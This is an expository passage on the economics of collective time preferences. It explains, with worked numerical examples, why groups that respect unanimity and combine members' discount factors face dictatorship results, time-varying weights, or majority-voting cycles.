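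So they agree to a trade in which the couple makes one investment tomorrow, as Patience wants, and does the reverse of 0.65 of an investment today, as Constantine wants. Constantine gains 0.0975 from today's part and loses 0.075 from tomorrow's, while Patience loses 0.0975 from today's part and gains 0.12 from tomorrow's. Each gains 0.0225 overall. The change in the table is this trade with 0.01 subtracted today.

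A group with a constant discount factor of 0.65 sees no value in either half of the bargain, so it would refuse if there were any charge. The couple would accept if it used the equal-weight sum, because the sum's discount factor rises from 0.65 to 0.685 after the first day, which gives the final unit a higher value. The falling discount rate that leads the couple to break its plans also lets it recognize such bargains.

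Jackson and Yariv write the proof in terms of consumption rather than felicity. They start from a stream with the same consumption at every date and make small changes at three of them. For any given member, an extra unit of consumption then adds the same felicity at all three dates. That amount may differ between members, but it only scales each member's total and cannot change its sign. The argument therefore works even if the members enjoy consumption differently.

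The loss from a compromise depends on how far the group's factor is from its members' factors. If the couple used 0.79, $k$ would have to be below 0.0001, the square of the distance to Patience's 0.8. The couple would still violate unanimity, but with a change this small it would lose almost nothing. The theorem rules out both 0.79 and 0.65, although a real household might well not notice the difference at 0.79.

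### Why the felicity must match too

The couple could instead use Patience's discount factor and average their felicities. Constantine would then have no influence over how much the future counts, but would still help decide what makes a day good. Jackson and Yariv's second step shows that this also violates unanimity.

Suppose that an extra unit of consumption on an ordinary day is worth 1 to each partner. On a lean day, when they have little, it is worth 2 to Patience and 4 to Constantine, and so 3 to the group. The coming days are all ordinary except for the fourth, which is lean. Now change the couple's consumption as follows, in units small enough that these values stay the same:

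| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 (lean) | Day 5 | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in consumption | +0.64 | −1.6 | +1 | −0.04 | +0.125 | |
| Worth to Constantine | 0.64 | −0.8 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| Worth to Patience | 0.64 | −1.28 | 0.64 | −0.041 | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| Worth to the group | 0.64 | −1.28 | 0.64 | −0.061 | 0.051 | −0.010 |

Over days 1 to 3, the change is the earlier bargain with $d = 0.8$ and no charge. It gives Constantine 0.09 and leaves Patience and the group indifferent. Days 4 and 5 add a small exchange that Patience likes and the group dislikes, because the group values consumption on the lean day more highly. Constantine also dislikes this exchange, but the gain from the first three days outweighs it. So both partners want the whole change, but the group rejects it.

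The same construction works in larger groups. The first three dates benefit every member whose discount factor differs from the group's, so those members will accept some small exchange at the other two. The group avoids the conflict only if its felicity matches that of the member whose discount factor it uses. Since this version of the argument requires five dates, Jackson and Yariv's conclusion also holds for any finite horizon of at least five periods, and they suggest that as few as three might be enough.

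### Zuber's theorem for private consumption

Stéphane Zuber had already found a similar conflict for groups whose members consume separately. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) considers a planner who satisfies unanimity, is time consistent and is history independent, which means that past consumption does not affect how the planner ranks future plans. The planner can meet these conditions only if each member's utility is additive over time and the planner ranks plans by a weighted sum of those utilities. Zuber does not assume in advance that members have additive utility or discount exponentially.

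The result depends a good deal on history independence. If two plans begin the same way, a time-consistent planner must rank them today in the same order as their remainders tomorrow. If tomorrow's ranking doesn't depend on what people consumed today, then today's ranking can't depend on the common beginning either. With private consumption, the two plans can differ in just one member's stream, and the stronger form of unanimity then requires the planner to prefer whichever plan that member prefers. So the member's own preferences must also be independent of the common beginning. Schwarz's wine drinker, who wants wine only if they had none the day before, violates this condition, so a planner who respects their wishes must take yesterday's consumption into account.

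The conditions also limit how much the planner can care about equality. A planner who wants Constantine and Patience to do equally well over their whole lives should favour Patience today if Constantine did better yesterday, and so has to know who did better. Bommier and Zuber (2009), in *The Pareto principle of optimal inequality*, find a related restriction under uncertainty. They imagine identical people who would all accept the same gamble. A planner who respects unanimity must accept it on their behalf, whether one draw decides everyone's outcome or each person has a separate draw. Separate draws, unlike a single draw, leave some people much better off than others, but the planner cannot reject them for that reason.

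The conditions so far don't require the members to be equally patient. Zuber adds a further condition, stationarity, which holds only if all members have the same constant discount rate. The reason is simpler than under common consumption. Suppose a planner who gives equal weight to both partners can provide either 10 units of felicity to Constantine or 7 to Patience. If the benefit comes today, the planner chooses Constantine's 10. If it comes tomorrow, Constantine's 10 is worth 5 and Patience's 7 is worth 5.6, so the planner chooses Patience. Each day of delay raises the value of Patience's benefit relative to Constantine's by a factor of 1.6, so for any positive weights, there is a pair of benefits whose ranking reverses when both are delayed.

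Zuber (2011) points out in *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* that macroeconomists generally assume a stationary planner. The result means they must also assume that people are equally patient. In Alcalá's version, a group's preferences are stationary and respect unanimity if and only if everyone discounts exponentially at the same rate and both the members' and the group's preferences are additive.

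Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, add dictatorship as the other possibility. The form of unanimity determines which version is right. A planner who gives Patience no weight is stationary, but is indifferent between two plans that differ only in how much Patience gets. The stronger form rules out this indifference, because one plan is better for Patience and no worse for Constantine. Under Jackson and Yariv's form, which applies only when every member strictly gains or no member loses, the planner may follow Constantine alone.

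Jackson and Yariv observe that a version of Zuber's result follows from theirs, because a planner who can rank all combinations of separate streams can also rank those in which everyone consumes the same. The reverse does not hold. When consumption is common, every change affects everybody, so the planner cannot test one member's preferences by changing that member's stream alone, and the proof therefore needs a bargain over three dates. Zuber's theorem does establish more about the members, whose additive utilities Jackson and Yariv assume.

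Common consumption also covers more than fishing grounds and public parks. Jackson and Yariv require only that each member can predict their own felicity from how much the group spends in each period. A town council that fixes its budget for the next ten years but leaves each year's division to later bargaining would qualify if the councillors could foresee the outcome.

### Which premises the result depends on

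The bargain needs a third date, because a couple that only divided consumption between today and tomorrow could use a factor of 0.65. Any change that is an improvement at both 0.5 and 0.8 is also an improvement at their average. Jackson and Yariv note that the average also works over longer periods if each plan contains only one benefit. A couple that used 0.65 would value 15 a day later at 9.75, so it would choose the 10 at every delay without overriding any preference the partners share. The choice between 10 and 15 is therefore enough to show that adding valuations leads to reversals, but not that a consistent couple must follow one partner.

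Unanimity and consistency can conflict again when the date of a single benefit is uncertain. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers a prize that arrives at a random time. If the group maximizes expected utility, unanimity again leads it to use a weighted sum of the members' discount functions, so its ranking is not stationary. A lottery over several dates has the same effect here as a stream of benefits spread over those dates.

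The paper also describes how the group can avoid following one member by giving up expected utility. Each member first finds the fixed delay they would consider as good as the lottery. For a prize that comes either today or in two days, with equal chances, this is about 0.68 days for Constantine and 0.89 for Patience. The group then averages these delays. Postponing the lottery by a day adds exactly one day to both figures and to their average, so the group's ranking is stationary. Multiplying the couple's valuations amounts to taking a weighted average of the delays, so it also gives a stationary ranking when there is only one prize, but it failed once the couple had 20 to enjoy first.

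The result also depends on members having different discount factors. If everyone has the same factor, the group can average the members' felicities and discount the result at that factor. This ranking is stationary, satisfies unanimity and gives everybody a say, even if one member loves concerts and another hates them. A group of three with factors of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 could still average the felicities of the two patient members, but it would have to ignore the third. It could equally well follow the impatient member and ignore the patient ones, however many there were.

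Independence probably matters less to the result than its place in the definition suggests. Without it, a group's discount factor might vary with how well off the group is, but near any constant stream, a smooth and stationary utility function still weights successive dates by powers of a single number. The three-date bargain therefore applies, and that number must match some member's discount factor. Hayashi and Lombardi likewise assume only that the group's ranking is stationary, not that it is additive, when they state the theorems.

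Without the smoothness and continuity assumptions, the couple need not follow one member entirely. They could follow Patience and consult Constantine only when Patience is exactly indifferent, though this would give Constantine little influence. The resulting ranking is stationary and respects unanimity, but no utility function can represent it.

The couple could also keep 0.65 and give up unanimity. Its plans would then be consistent, but it would refuse some bargains that both partners want. Several economists have proposed weaker forms of unanimity that would permit this.

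### What "dictator" means here

*Collective Time Preferences*, an early summary of the theorem by Jackson and Yariv, gives "appointing a dictator" as the only solution, even when all members have the same felicity. The phrase suggests a person with authority over the rest, but the proof shows only that, for one set of members with given preferences, the group's ranking must coincide with one member's. If the members' preferences change, the group may follow a different member.

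Pakhnin calls this ex post dictatorship and contrasts it with the ex ante kind that usually concerns social choice theorists. An ex ante dictator's preferences prevail whatever the members turn out to want. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known result about combining people's rankings, is about this kind of dictator. Pakhnin notes that Gerber calls the weaker, ex post notion "local dictatorship".

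A group's ranking can be dictatorial in Jackson and Yariv's sense even when it comes from a rule most people would call democratic, such as always following the median member. Suppose five villagers share a fishing ground and have discount factors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Under this rule, the village sets its catch as the villager with 0.7 would like. If the two least patient villagers leave and two newcomers with factors of 0.95 replace them, the village follows the person with 0.9 instead. Nobody holds the median position by right, and everyone's patience helps determine who does hold it.

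If the original five villagers all have the same felicity, then under the three-date change with $d = 0.7$ and $k = 0.001$, the villagers with 0.6 and 0.8 each gain 0.009, the villagers with 0.5 and 0.9 each gain 0.039, and the median villager loses 0.001. The village still refuses the change, because the other four villagers' preferences count only when the median villager is indifferent or agrees with them, however much they stand to gain.

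### The same difficulty with beliefs

Groups face a similar problem when their members disagree about what is likely to happen. Someone who maximizes expected utility multiplies the felicity of each possible outcome by the probability they assign to it and adds up the results. Someone who discounts the future does the same with dates in place of outcomes and discount weights in place of probabilities, and the weights, once normalized, also add up to one. Jackson and Yariv point out this parallel and connect their theorem with Philippe Mongin's 1995 and 1998 papers, which showed that a group cannot in general combine its members' different probabilities into one representative probability.

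The parallel is not exact. Mongin's conflict arises when members differ in both tastes and beliefs. If they differ only in beliefs, a planner can average their probabilities, since the result is itself a set of probabilities. With discounting, the conflict arises even when tastes are identical, because an average of different exponential discount functions is never exponential. Jackson and Yariv say that neither result can be translated into the other, and that their proof needs quite different techniques.

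Later work on beliefs has found similar conflicts. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, show that unanimity can clash with statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its result is better in every possible state of the world. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) allows people to hold a range of probabilities. It combines unanimity with the requirement that society prefer an option only if at least one member does. Under these conditions, society can give weight to several people only if they share a single probability estimate. Otherwise, one person must determine both society's tastes and its beliefs.

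A planner arguably has less reason to set aside a unanimous preference when people differ in their discount rates than when they differ in their beliefs. Suppose two partners both want to move to a certain town, one because they love heat and expect it to be hot, the other because they love cold and expect it to be cold. At least one of them will be disappointed, so a planner has some reason to give their agreement less weight. Constantine and Patience also agree to the three-date bargain for opposite reasons, since Constantine mainly wants the gain today and Patience mainly wants the one the day after tomorrow. But neither has made a mistake, and both will get what they expect.

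Hayashi and Lombardi dispute the contrast between beliefs and patience. They argue that nobody can prove a subjective probability wrong, and that beliefs and patience both depend on upbringing, education and income, for which people are not fully responsible. If Constantine is impatient because he had a poor childhood, they would ask why society should endorse a plan whose only advantage is that it suits his impatience. This argument has some force for a government that sets policy for rich and poor citizens, but less for the couple, who would be refusing a bargain they both understand and want, just to keep their discount factor constant.

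### The unstated assumption of time invariance

Jackson and Yariv's proof compares the group's ranking with the members' rankings at a single date and does not cover how the group will judge the same plans later. By itself, it shows only that a group that respects unanimity and follows more than one discount factor cannot have a stationary ranking. To conclude that the group will abandon its plans, we must also assume time invariance.

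Jackson and Yariv come close to stating this assumption in a footnote to the 2015 version of their paper. They remark that their condition resembles the usual idea of keeping to a plan when people evaluate streams "in the same way in each period". Millner and Heal quote this footnote and object that a group need not evaluate streams in the same way each period, and could keep to its plans by changing the members' weights over time.

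Zuber's conditions are easier to interpret because they treat time consistency and stationarity separately. A history-independent planner must ignore past consumption but may take the date into account. Such a planner can be time consistent and respect unanimity while Constantine and Patience keep their different discount factors. The planner's ranking is then not stationary and must also change from one date to the next.

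## Staying consistent by changing the weights over time

Constantine and Patience can keep their plan to wait for the 15 if Patience has more say tomorrow than today. Suppose that tomorrow they give Constantine's valuation a weight of 0.385 and Patience's a weight of 0.615. Taking the 10 at once is then worth 10, and the 15 a day later is worth 0.385 × 7.5 + 0.615 × 12 = 10.27, so they wait as planned.

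In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) use this possibility to object to Jackson and Yariv's theorem. They argue that the theorem rules out stationarity, not time consistency, so a group can give weight to more than one discount factor and still stick to its plans if it gives up time invariance.

### How the weights must change

Suppose that at date $\tau$ a group compares two plans that both begin with $a$ and then continue with different streams. If $w_i(\tau)$ is member $i$'s weight at that date, a plan that continues with $c$ is worth

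$$W_\tau(a,c) = \sum_i w_i(\tau)\,u_i(a) + \sum_i w_i(\tau)\,\beta_i\,U_i(c).$$

The first sum is the same for both plans, so only the second affects the choice. It is a weighted sum of the members' valuations of $c$, with weights $w_i(\tau)\beta_i$. One period later, the group ranks the continuations by a sum with weights $w_i(\tau+1)$. The two rankings agree if the new weights are proportional to $w_i(\tau)\beta_i$. The group must therefore multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period, and then rescale the weights so that they add up to one:

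$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{w_i(0)\,\beta_i^\tau}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\beta_j^\tau}$$

If the couple starts with equal weights, the rule gives these figures:

| Day of decision | Constantine's weight | Patience's weight | Offer a day later that matches 10 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.615 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.719 | 13.97 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.913 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 12.5 |

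On day 0, the couple planned that on day 2 it would wait for anything above 13.97, because by then most of the discounted value would belong to Patience. On day 2, the rule sets Patience's weight equal to Patience's share of that value. The couple therefore keeps every plan, but it violates time invariance because it treats the same offer differently on different days. It refuses to wait for 14 on day 0 but agrees to on day 2.

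Millner and Heal presented the rule as the only one that keeps such a group consistent. In a correction also titled *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Ma (2023) showed that other rules can work too, but that this one is necessary if all the members have different discount factors. For example, if two members share both a discount factor and a felicity function, then under common consumption the group can move weight from one to the other without changing any of its rankings, which the couple cannot do.

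Alcalá derives the same rule differently, by working out how people who pool their savings would divide consumption efficiently over time. Their best plan includes the changing weights, so the members do not need to agree on them separately. Under this rule, a member whose weight is zero at any date can never regain influence. An artificial agent that acts for several people can also use the rule.

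### Which day counts as the first

The couple's preferences do not determine whether a planner should use this rule or keep the weights equal. Each partner is both time consistent and time invariant, so a planner who wants the group to resemble its members has equally good reason to preserve either property.

Millner and Heal offer an interpretation in which the weights do not really change. Constantine might measure his welfare only by what lies ahead, or he might add up his whole life from day 0, discounting each day back to that date. He would make the same choices either way, because he cannot alter the past and discounting back to day 0 multiplies everything still to come by the same number. If the planner adds up whole lives, constant equal weights are enough for consistency. A unit of felicity on day 10 contributes 0.001 to Constantine's total and 0.107 to Patience's, so Patience accounts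 for 99.1% of the sum, as in the table.

This makes the rule look less arbitrary. But although Constantine enjoys day 10, when it arrives, as much as he enjoyed day 0, the planner must hold the odd belief that this enjoyment adds almost nothing to his life because it was still far away on day 0.

The starting date can also change a decision. If the couple starts counting on Monday, they take 10 that day rather than 15 on Tuesday. If they start on Sunday, Patience's weight is already 0.615 on Monday, and they wait, even though neither partner's preferences differ between the two cases. A couple might reasonably count from the day they moved in together, but a village that has always fished the same water has no obvious first day.

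### The twins' inheritance

Millner and Heal's main argument for consistency concerns identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who are equally wealthy and have no children. On their 60th birthday they inherit a fortune from a cousin they never met, who left no will. A planner divides the money equally between Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient. If the planner is time consistent, this division is final, and each sister spends her share as she likes.

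A time-invariant planner who returns ten years later divides the money again without regard to the past. Suppose each sister received £100,000, and that each year Ada spent a tenth of what she had left and Bertha a fiftieth. Ada now has about £35,000 and Bertha about £82,000. Because their preferences have not changed, the planner moves about £23,400 from Bertha to Ada to make them equal again. Ada continues to spend faster than Bertha, so the planner will take money from Bertha again at the next visit.

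Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair to Bertha. They give two possible reasons. Ada may still enjoy the memory of her spending, although we cannot infer this from her choices about the future. Or the date of the inheritance may matter morally in itself, in which case a fair planner should consider everything the sisters have had since then.

The example is persuasive, but largely because consumption in it is private. Ada has had more than Bertha, and she had it at her own request. Constantine and Patience share everything, so after ten days Constantine has enjoyed exactly what Patience has, yet he has lost nearly all his weight.

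The best defence of the rule here is that Constantine's preferences have already been taken into account. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, discusses a similar case from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin for it than choose either child herself. Benjamin loses the toss. He then reminds his mother that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has already had his chance, even though he got nothing from it. If she agreed, his overall chance of winning would have been three-quarters.

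Constantine's early influence could count in the same way, provided that he had a chance to use it. If the couple had nothing to decide for the first ten days, his weight would have fallen to 0.009 by their first decision, and he would have gained nothing from his earlier influence.

### The ant and the grasshopper

Hayashi asks more directly whether it is fair for someone who consumed early to get less later. In the ancient fable, a cicada that sang all summer begs an ant for grain in winter, and the ant refuses. In Disney's version, the ants take the grasshopper in and feed him, and he plays the fiddle in return.

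In Hayashi's model of the ant and the grasshopper, each animal starts the summer with two units of food. The ant eats one and stores one, and the grasshopper eats both. If they split the stored unit in winter, the ant eats 1 and then 0.5, and the grasshopper eats 2 and then 0.5. A consistent planner who endorses this split must also have endorsed the whole outcome in the summer, when it would have looked clearly unfair to the ant. But a planner who considers only the winter sees two hungry animals and one unit of food, and has no reason to give it all to the ant. Either choice is therefore a problem for a consistent planner who wants to be fair at both dates and ignore the past.

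Hayashi's solution is to let the past affect the weights. He considers planners who care about equality between lifetime totals, and shows that those who stay consistent must give less weight to members who have already had more. Suppose a unit of food is worth the same to both animals in either season and neither discounts the future. Such a planner gives the ant the whole stored unit, so that each animal ends up with two units in total. If the grasshopper is starving and its first mouthful is worth far more than the ant's last, the planner may give the grasshopper some of the stored unit, but less than half.

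Hayashi also proves that a planner who adds up utilities has to follow the same rule as the couple. Under that rule, the weights depend on the date and on the members' patience, but not on what anyone has consumed. If the ant's discount factor is 0.8 and the grasshopper's is 0.5, the ant's weight rises from 0.5 in summer to 0.615 in winter. It would rise just as much if thieves had emptied the grasshopper's store and left it with nothing to eat all summer.

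So the rule does not capture why the ancient ending seems fair. It penalizes impatient people, who have often, but not always, consumed more. In the twins' case, Ada had consumed more because the planner let her act on her impatience. A planner who objects to helping Ada because of what she has already had should keep a record of consumption, as Hayashi's equality-minded planner does, and should expect to give up history independence.

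### Decisions between generations

The case for consistency is weaker when different people make the earlier and later decisions. In a 2015 working paper, Millner and Heal wrote that time invariance has "considerable appeal" for decisions between generations. By 2018 they had narrowed this to a claim about how such decisions are likely to be made, and said explicitly that it did not show how society ought to judge.

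Their example is a nation that discovers enough oil to pay for public goods for many generations. Some citizens are Avaricious and care little about later generations, while others are Benevolent and care a great deal. The citizens alive in each period decide how much oil to extract.

A planner could stay consistent by adding up the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live. But the living would then have to set aside their own opinions about how much later generations matter. Millner and Heal doubt that people would do this, and think each generation is more likely to compromise among its own members' opinions. If the mix of opinions stays the same, each generation will reach the same compromise, with time measured from its own present, and the nation's choices will be time invariant.

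This is a reasonable prediction, but the result is unattractive. With constant weights, each generation plans for its successors to be more patient than it is, and the successors then revise the plan in their own favour.

A better moral argument for invariance follows from what went wrong for Ada and Bertha. Suppose the nation starts with equal weights on Avaricious citizens, who discount at 5% a year, and Benevolent ones, who discount at 1%. Under the consistent rule, the Avaricious share of the weight falls to 24% after 30 years and 2% after a century. Ada could hardly complain about a similar loss, because she had already spent her money. But the Avaricious citizens of the next century will not have spent anything, and they would lose their influence because people with similar opinions had used it before they were born.

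A nation can protect its plans only by giving later citizens unequal influence for reasons that have nothing to do with them. If it instead treats every generation's opinions alike, it has to let each generation overturn the previous one's plan.

### Whether the first date rules all the others

Hayashi worries that a planner who follows an earlier judgment merely because it came first is a "slave" of the past. In his example, a borrower who repays a debt only to avoid punishment has a practical reason, but there should also be a reason, based on people's welfare now, why repayment is right. He therefore asks that each date's judgment have the same acceptable form as the first, even though the weights differ. Some principles cannot meet this test. For instance, a planner who treats people as interchangeable at the start may be unable to do so later, when they have had different lives.

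A theorem about generations seems to prove that this worry is justified. Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, recount that in 1978 Ferejohn and Page applied Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining rankings to an endless sequence of generations. These conditions include unanimity and the requirement that society's ranking of two options depend only on how the members rank those two. They force a dictator when society has finitely many members, but allow other rules when it has infinitely many. Ferejohn and Page showed that if any rule meets these conditions and stationarity as well, the first generation must be a dictator. A later generation cannot be the dictator, because stationarity allows society to drop the first period from a comparison but never a later one on its own.

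Ferejohn and Page left open whether such a rule exists. Packel answered in 1980 that it does not, even if society's ranking can be intransitive and depend on other options. Bossert and Suzumura strengthened this result by allowing society to leave some options unranked and by considering only generations that do not care about the past.

Their proof needs only one pattern of preferences. Suppose that odd-numbered generations want parks in their own time and even-numbered ones want roads. The first generation also wants parks in the third period, if its own period is the same either way. Consider three plans:

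| Plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | roads | roads | parks | roads | alternating |
| B | roads | parks | roads | parks | alternating |
| C | parks | roads | parks | roads | alternating |

Every generation prefers A to B, so society must too. Both plans begin with roads. If society drops that first period and moves everything else one period earlier, A becomes B and B becomes C. Stationarity then requires society to prefer B to C. But everyone prefers C to B, because C gives every generation what it wants in its own time and B does this for none of them.

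Bossert and Suzumura find this form of stationarity too demanding, because the first generation's preferences still count after its period has passed. They propose dropping a generation's preferences along with its period, and assume that each generation cares only about its own period. Only one rule then meets their conditions, which include Arrow's and a requirement that society be indifferent whenever every generation is. Under this rule, the first generation decides, the second decides if the first is indifferent, and so on, so the smallest gain to the first generation outweighs any loss to all the others.

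These results do not show that the couple's changing weights make the first day a dictator. Ferejohn and Page assumed stationarity, which the couple has given up. The later result also depends heavily on Arrow's restriction, which keeps society from considering how much each generation gains or loses. A planner who can compare those amounts could multiply each generation's felicity by 0.98 for every generation of delay and add up the results. Dropping the first generation and its period would leave the ranking of the rest unchanged, and later generations would still count.

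The first day does bind the couple to a limited extent. Its weights, together with the partners' discount factors, determine the weights on every later day, and the couple cannot reconsider them without becoming inconsistent. But the weights shift steadily towards Patience, who cared more about the later days, so this constraint does not favour the partner who was more eager to consume on the first day.

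## Why majority voting over plans goes in circles

To add up its members' valuations, a group has to agree on weights and work out how much each member would gain or lose. In a majority vote, members only have to say which of two plans they prefer.

Voting between pairs of plans also avoids the couple's reversals. Suppose Constantine and Patience take in a lodger with a discount factor of 0.2, who shares whatever the household gets. Constantine and the lodger prefer 10 today to 15 tomorrow, and still do when both offers are delayed equally, so the 10 always wins by two votes to one. Likewise, if two longer plans begin the same way, a vote between them today has the same result as a vote tomorrow between what remains of them. Pairwise voting is therefore stationary, time invariant and time consistent. It also satisfies unanimity.

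Voting can do all this without following one member because the theorem about group utility functions assumes that the group can rank its plans. A voting group may have no ranking, because it can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

### A cycle among three plans

Jackson and Yariv give an example with three members whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. The first cares only about today, and the last doesn't discount at all. With a convenient choice of numbers, the three plans provide these amounts of felicity:

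| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Worth at factor 0 | Worth at 0.5 | Worth at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The late plan beats the level one because the most and least patient members both prefer it. The early plan beats the late one because the two less patient members prefer it, and the level plan beats the early one because the two more patient members prefer it. So whichever plan the group adopts, a majority would rather have another.

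The extreme discount factors only simplify the arithmetic. With factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, every member ranks the three plans as before, so the cycle remains.

If the group votes on two of the plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome. Even though each pairwise vote would have the same result tomorrow, a member could then overturn the chosen plan by proposing the one that beats it.

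### How the median member's plan loses

In a majority vote, the median voter's favourite beats every other option when the options lie along a single line, such as a tax rate, and voters like an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Although people who differ only in their discount factors lie along a line, plans for three or more periods do not, because a group can move consumption from the middle to both ends as well as bring it forward or put it off.

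Pakhnin shows what goes wrong when three members share a fixed stock over three periods. Each member's felicity in a period is the logarithm of what they consume, so each wants consumption in a period to equal the previous period's consumption times their own discount factor. Suppose the household has 175 litres of heating oil for three days. Constantine, who is now the median member, would burn 100 litres, then 50, then 25.

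A majority will vote for a small change to any plan with a different pattern. If the household plans to burn more than half as much oil on the second day as on the first, Constantine and the lodger will vote to move some from the second day to the first. If it plans to burn less than half as much, Constantine and Patience will vote to move some from the first day to the second. The same reasoning applies to the second and third days. So only Constantine's plan could beat all the others.

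But Constantine's plan loses to one that burns 101 litres, then 48, then 26. Under the new plan, the lodger gains 0.0034 units of discounted felicity and Patience gains 0.0024, while Constantine loses 0.0007. The lodger gains mainly from the extra litre on the first day, and Patience from the extra litre on the third. The same three-date bargain rules out a compromise discount factor, but here the lodger, who is impatient, and Patience, who is patient, have enough votes to impose it on Constantine, who is in the middle. Their plan would be voted down too, because Constantine and Patience would vote to move a little oil from the first day to the second.

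The household therefore has no Condorcet winner, a plan that would beat every other in a pairwise vote. (The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who described voting cycles in 1785.)

### How general the problem is

Richard Boylan and Richard McKelvey found this failure well before Jackson and Yariv, who cite that earlier work as the closest to their own voting result. Boylan, Ledyard and McKelvey (1991), in *Political Competition in a Model of Economic Growth*, studied an economy that divides its output between consumption and investment. Voters get the same utility from a given amount of consumption within a period but have different discount factors, and candidates can commit to plans of any length. For every feasible plan, a majority prefers some small change to it. If the plan is the best one for some constant discount factor, all voters, or all but one, prefer a change. Changing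 at most three consecutive periods is enough to win this support. Boylan and McKelvey (1995), in *Voting over economic plans*, find that a majority can defeat any plan once a group can commit at least three periods ahead.

Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. In a village of 100 people with different discount factors, 99 could support a change to the median member's favourite plan, so even a rule requiring 99 votes for any amendment would not protect that plan.

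Jackson and Yariv's general result is that majority preferences over all possible streams are intransitive if there are at least three members, all have the same continuous and increasing felicity, and no majority shares a discount factor. Smaller groups may share one, but a majority that did would agree about every pair of plans and outvote everyone else.

The proof shows how to construct a cycle. A member with discount factor $\beta$ values changes in felicity of $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ on successive days at

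$$x_0 + x_1\beta + x_2\beta^2.$$

This is a quadratic in $\beta$, and a quadratic can pass through any three points with different values of $\beta$. Somebody who knows three members' discount factors can therefore design a change that gives each of them any gain or loss desired. For the household, three such changes, in suitably small units of felicity, are:

| Change on days 1, 2 and 3 | Lodger (0.2) | Constantine (0.5) | Patience (0.8) |
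|---|---|---|---|
| −17, +65, −50 | −6 | +3 | +3 |
| +19, −100, +100 | +3 | −6 | +3 |
| −2, +35, −50 | +3 | +3 | −6 |

Each change passes by two votes to one. But the changes for each day add up to zero, so after three votes the household is back to its original plan.

A larger group with an odd number of members can form three blocs: those with the median discount factor, those with lower factors and those with higher ones. Under Jackson and Yariv's condition, any two blocs make a majority. The construction is the same, except that the changes need more dates because there are more discount factors to match.

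Jackson and Yariv also show that voting does not cycle if any two available plans differ only by a shift of consumption in one direction, earlier or later. A household with a fixed stock and only two days to plan for always meets this condition, because more oil on one day means less on the other. With three days, the shift from the middle to both ends becomes possible.

### Voting only on members' favourite plans

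A group can exclude such shifts from the vote. In *Social choice and economic growth*, Beck (1978) showed that majority rule can have an equilibrium when citizens choose a path of economic growth. As Pakhnin describes the procedure, each member nominates their favorite plan, and the group votes on every pair of nominations.

In the household's case, the nominations are roughly:

| Nominated by | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
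|---|---|---|---|
| Lodger | 141 | 28 | 6 |
| Constantine | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Patience | 72 | 57 | 46 |

Constantine's plan beats Patience's with the lodger's vote and beats the lodger's with Patience's vote. Millner and Heal (2014), in *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, explain why the median wins more generally. In their model, the best plans for any two discount factors cross exactly once, and the less patient plan provides more before the crossing date and less afterwards. Voters comparing the two plans are therefore only choosing whether to consume earlier or later. If Constantine thinks that the extra oil on the first day outweighs the later losses, anyone less patient must think so too. Preferences over the nominated plans are then single-peaked, as the median voter theorem requires.

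The plan of 101, 48 and 26 is not on the ballot because it is nobody's favourite, even though two of the three members prefer it to the winner. Borissov, Pakhnin and Puppe object in *On Discounting and Voting in a Simple Growth Model* (2015) that Beck's procedure produces a stable result only by severely restricting the choice of plans. The procedure also relies on members nominating their real favourites. If Patience could nominate the 101-litre plan instead, Constantine's plan would lose.

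### Electing candidates who cannot make lasting promises

Boylan and colleagues found that elections also lead to the median voter's plan if candidates cannot commit beyond the current period. In their model, two candidates who care only about winning each propose how much to consume now, and voters judge the proposals by their own discounted felicity. For any finite number of periods, the only equilibrium in which everyone acts rationally at every stage gives the median voter's best plan. As the number of periods grows, this plan approaches their best plan for an unlimited future.

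The household can work out the result by starting from the last day. On the third day it will burn whatever oil remains. On the second day it only has to split the remaining oil between two days, and Constantine's preferred split, two-thirds that day and one-third the next, will win. Everyone foresees this on the first day, so they only have to decide how much to burn that day. The lodger wants 141 litres, Constantine 100 and Patience 72, and a candidate who proposes 100 cannot lose.

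The bargain between the lodger and Patience now fails. If they voted to burn 101 litres on the first day, 74 would remain. On the second day the lodger would vote with Constantine to burn 49.3 litres instead of the agreed 48, leaving 24.7 for the third. Patience would have less oil on both later days than under Constantine's plan, and so has no reason to vote for burning 101 litres on the first.

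The couple that adds up its valuations needs commitment to protect its plan from a later change of mind, but when candidates can commit, voters can unite against any plan. *Political competition in a model of economic growth* (1996), the published version of the paper by Boylan and colleagues, concludes that the ability to commit to policies over several periods makes economic plans less politically stable. It also considers candidates who can commit for a limited time and choose the plan that minimizes the largest possible vote against it. The result is a political business cycle, in which electoral competition makes the economy fluctuate.

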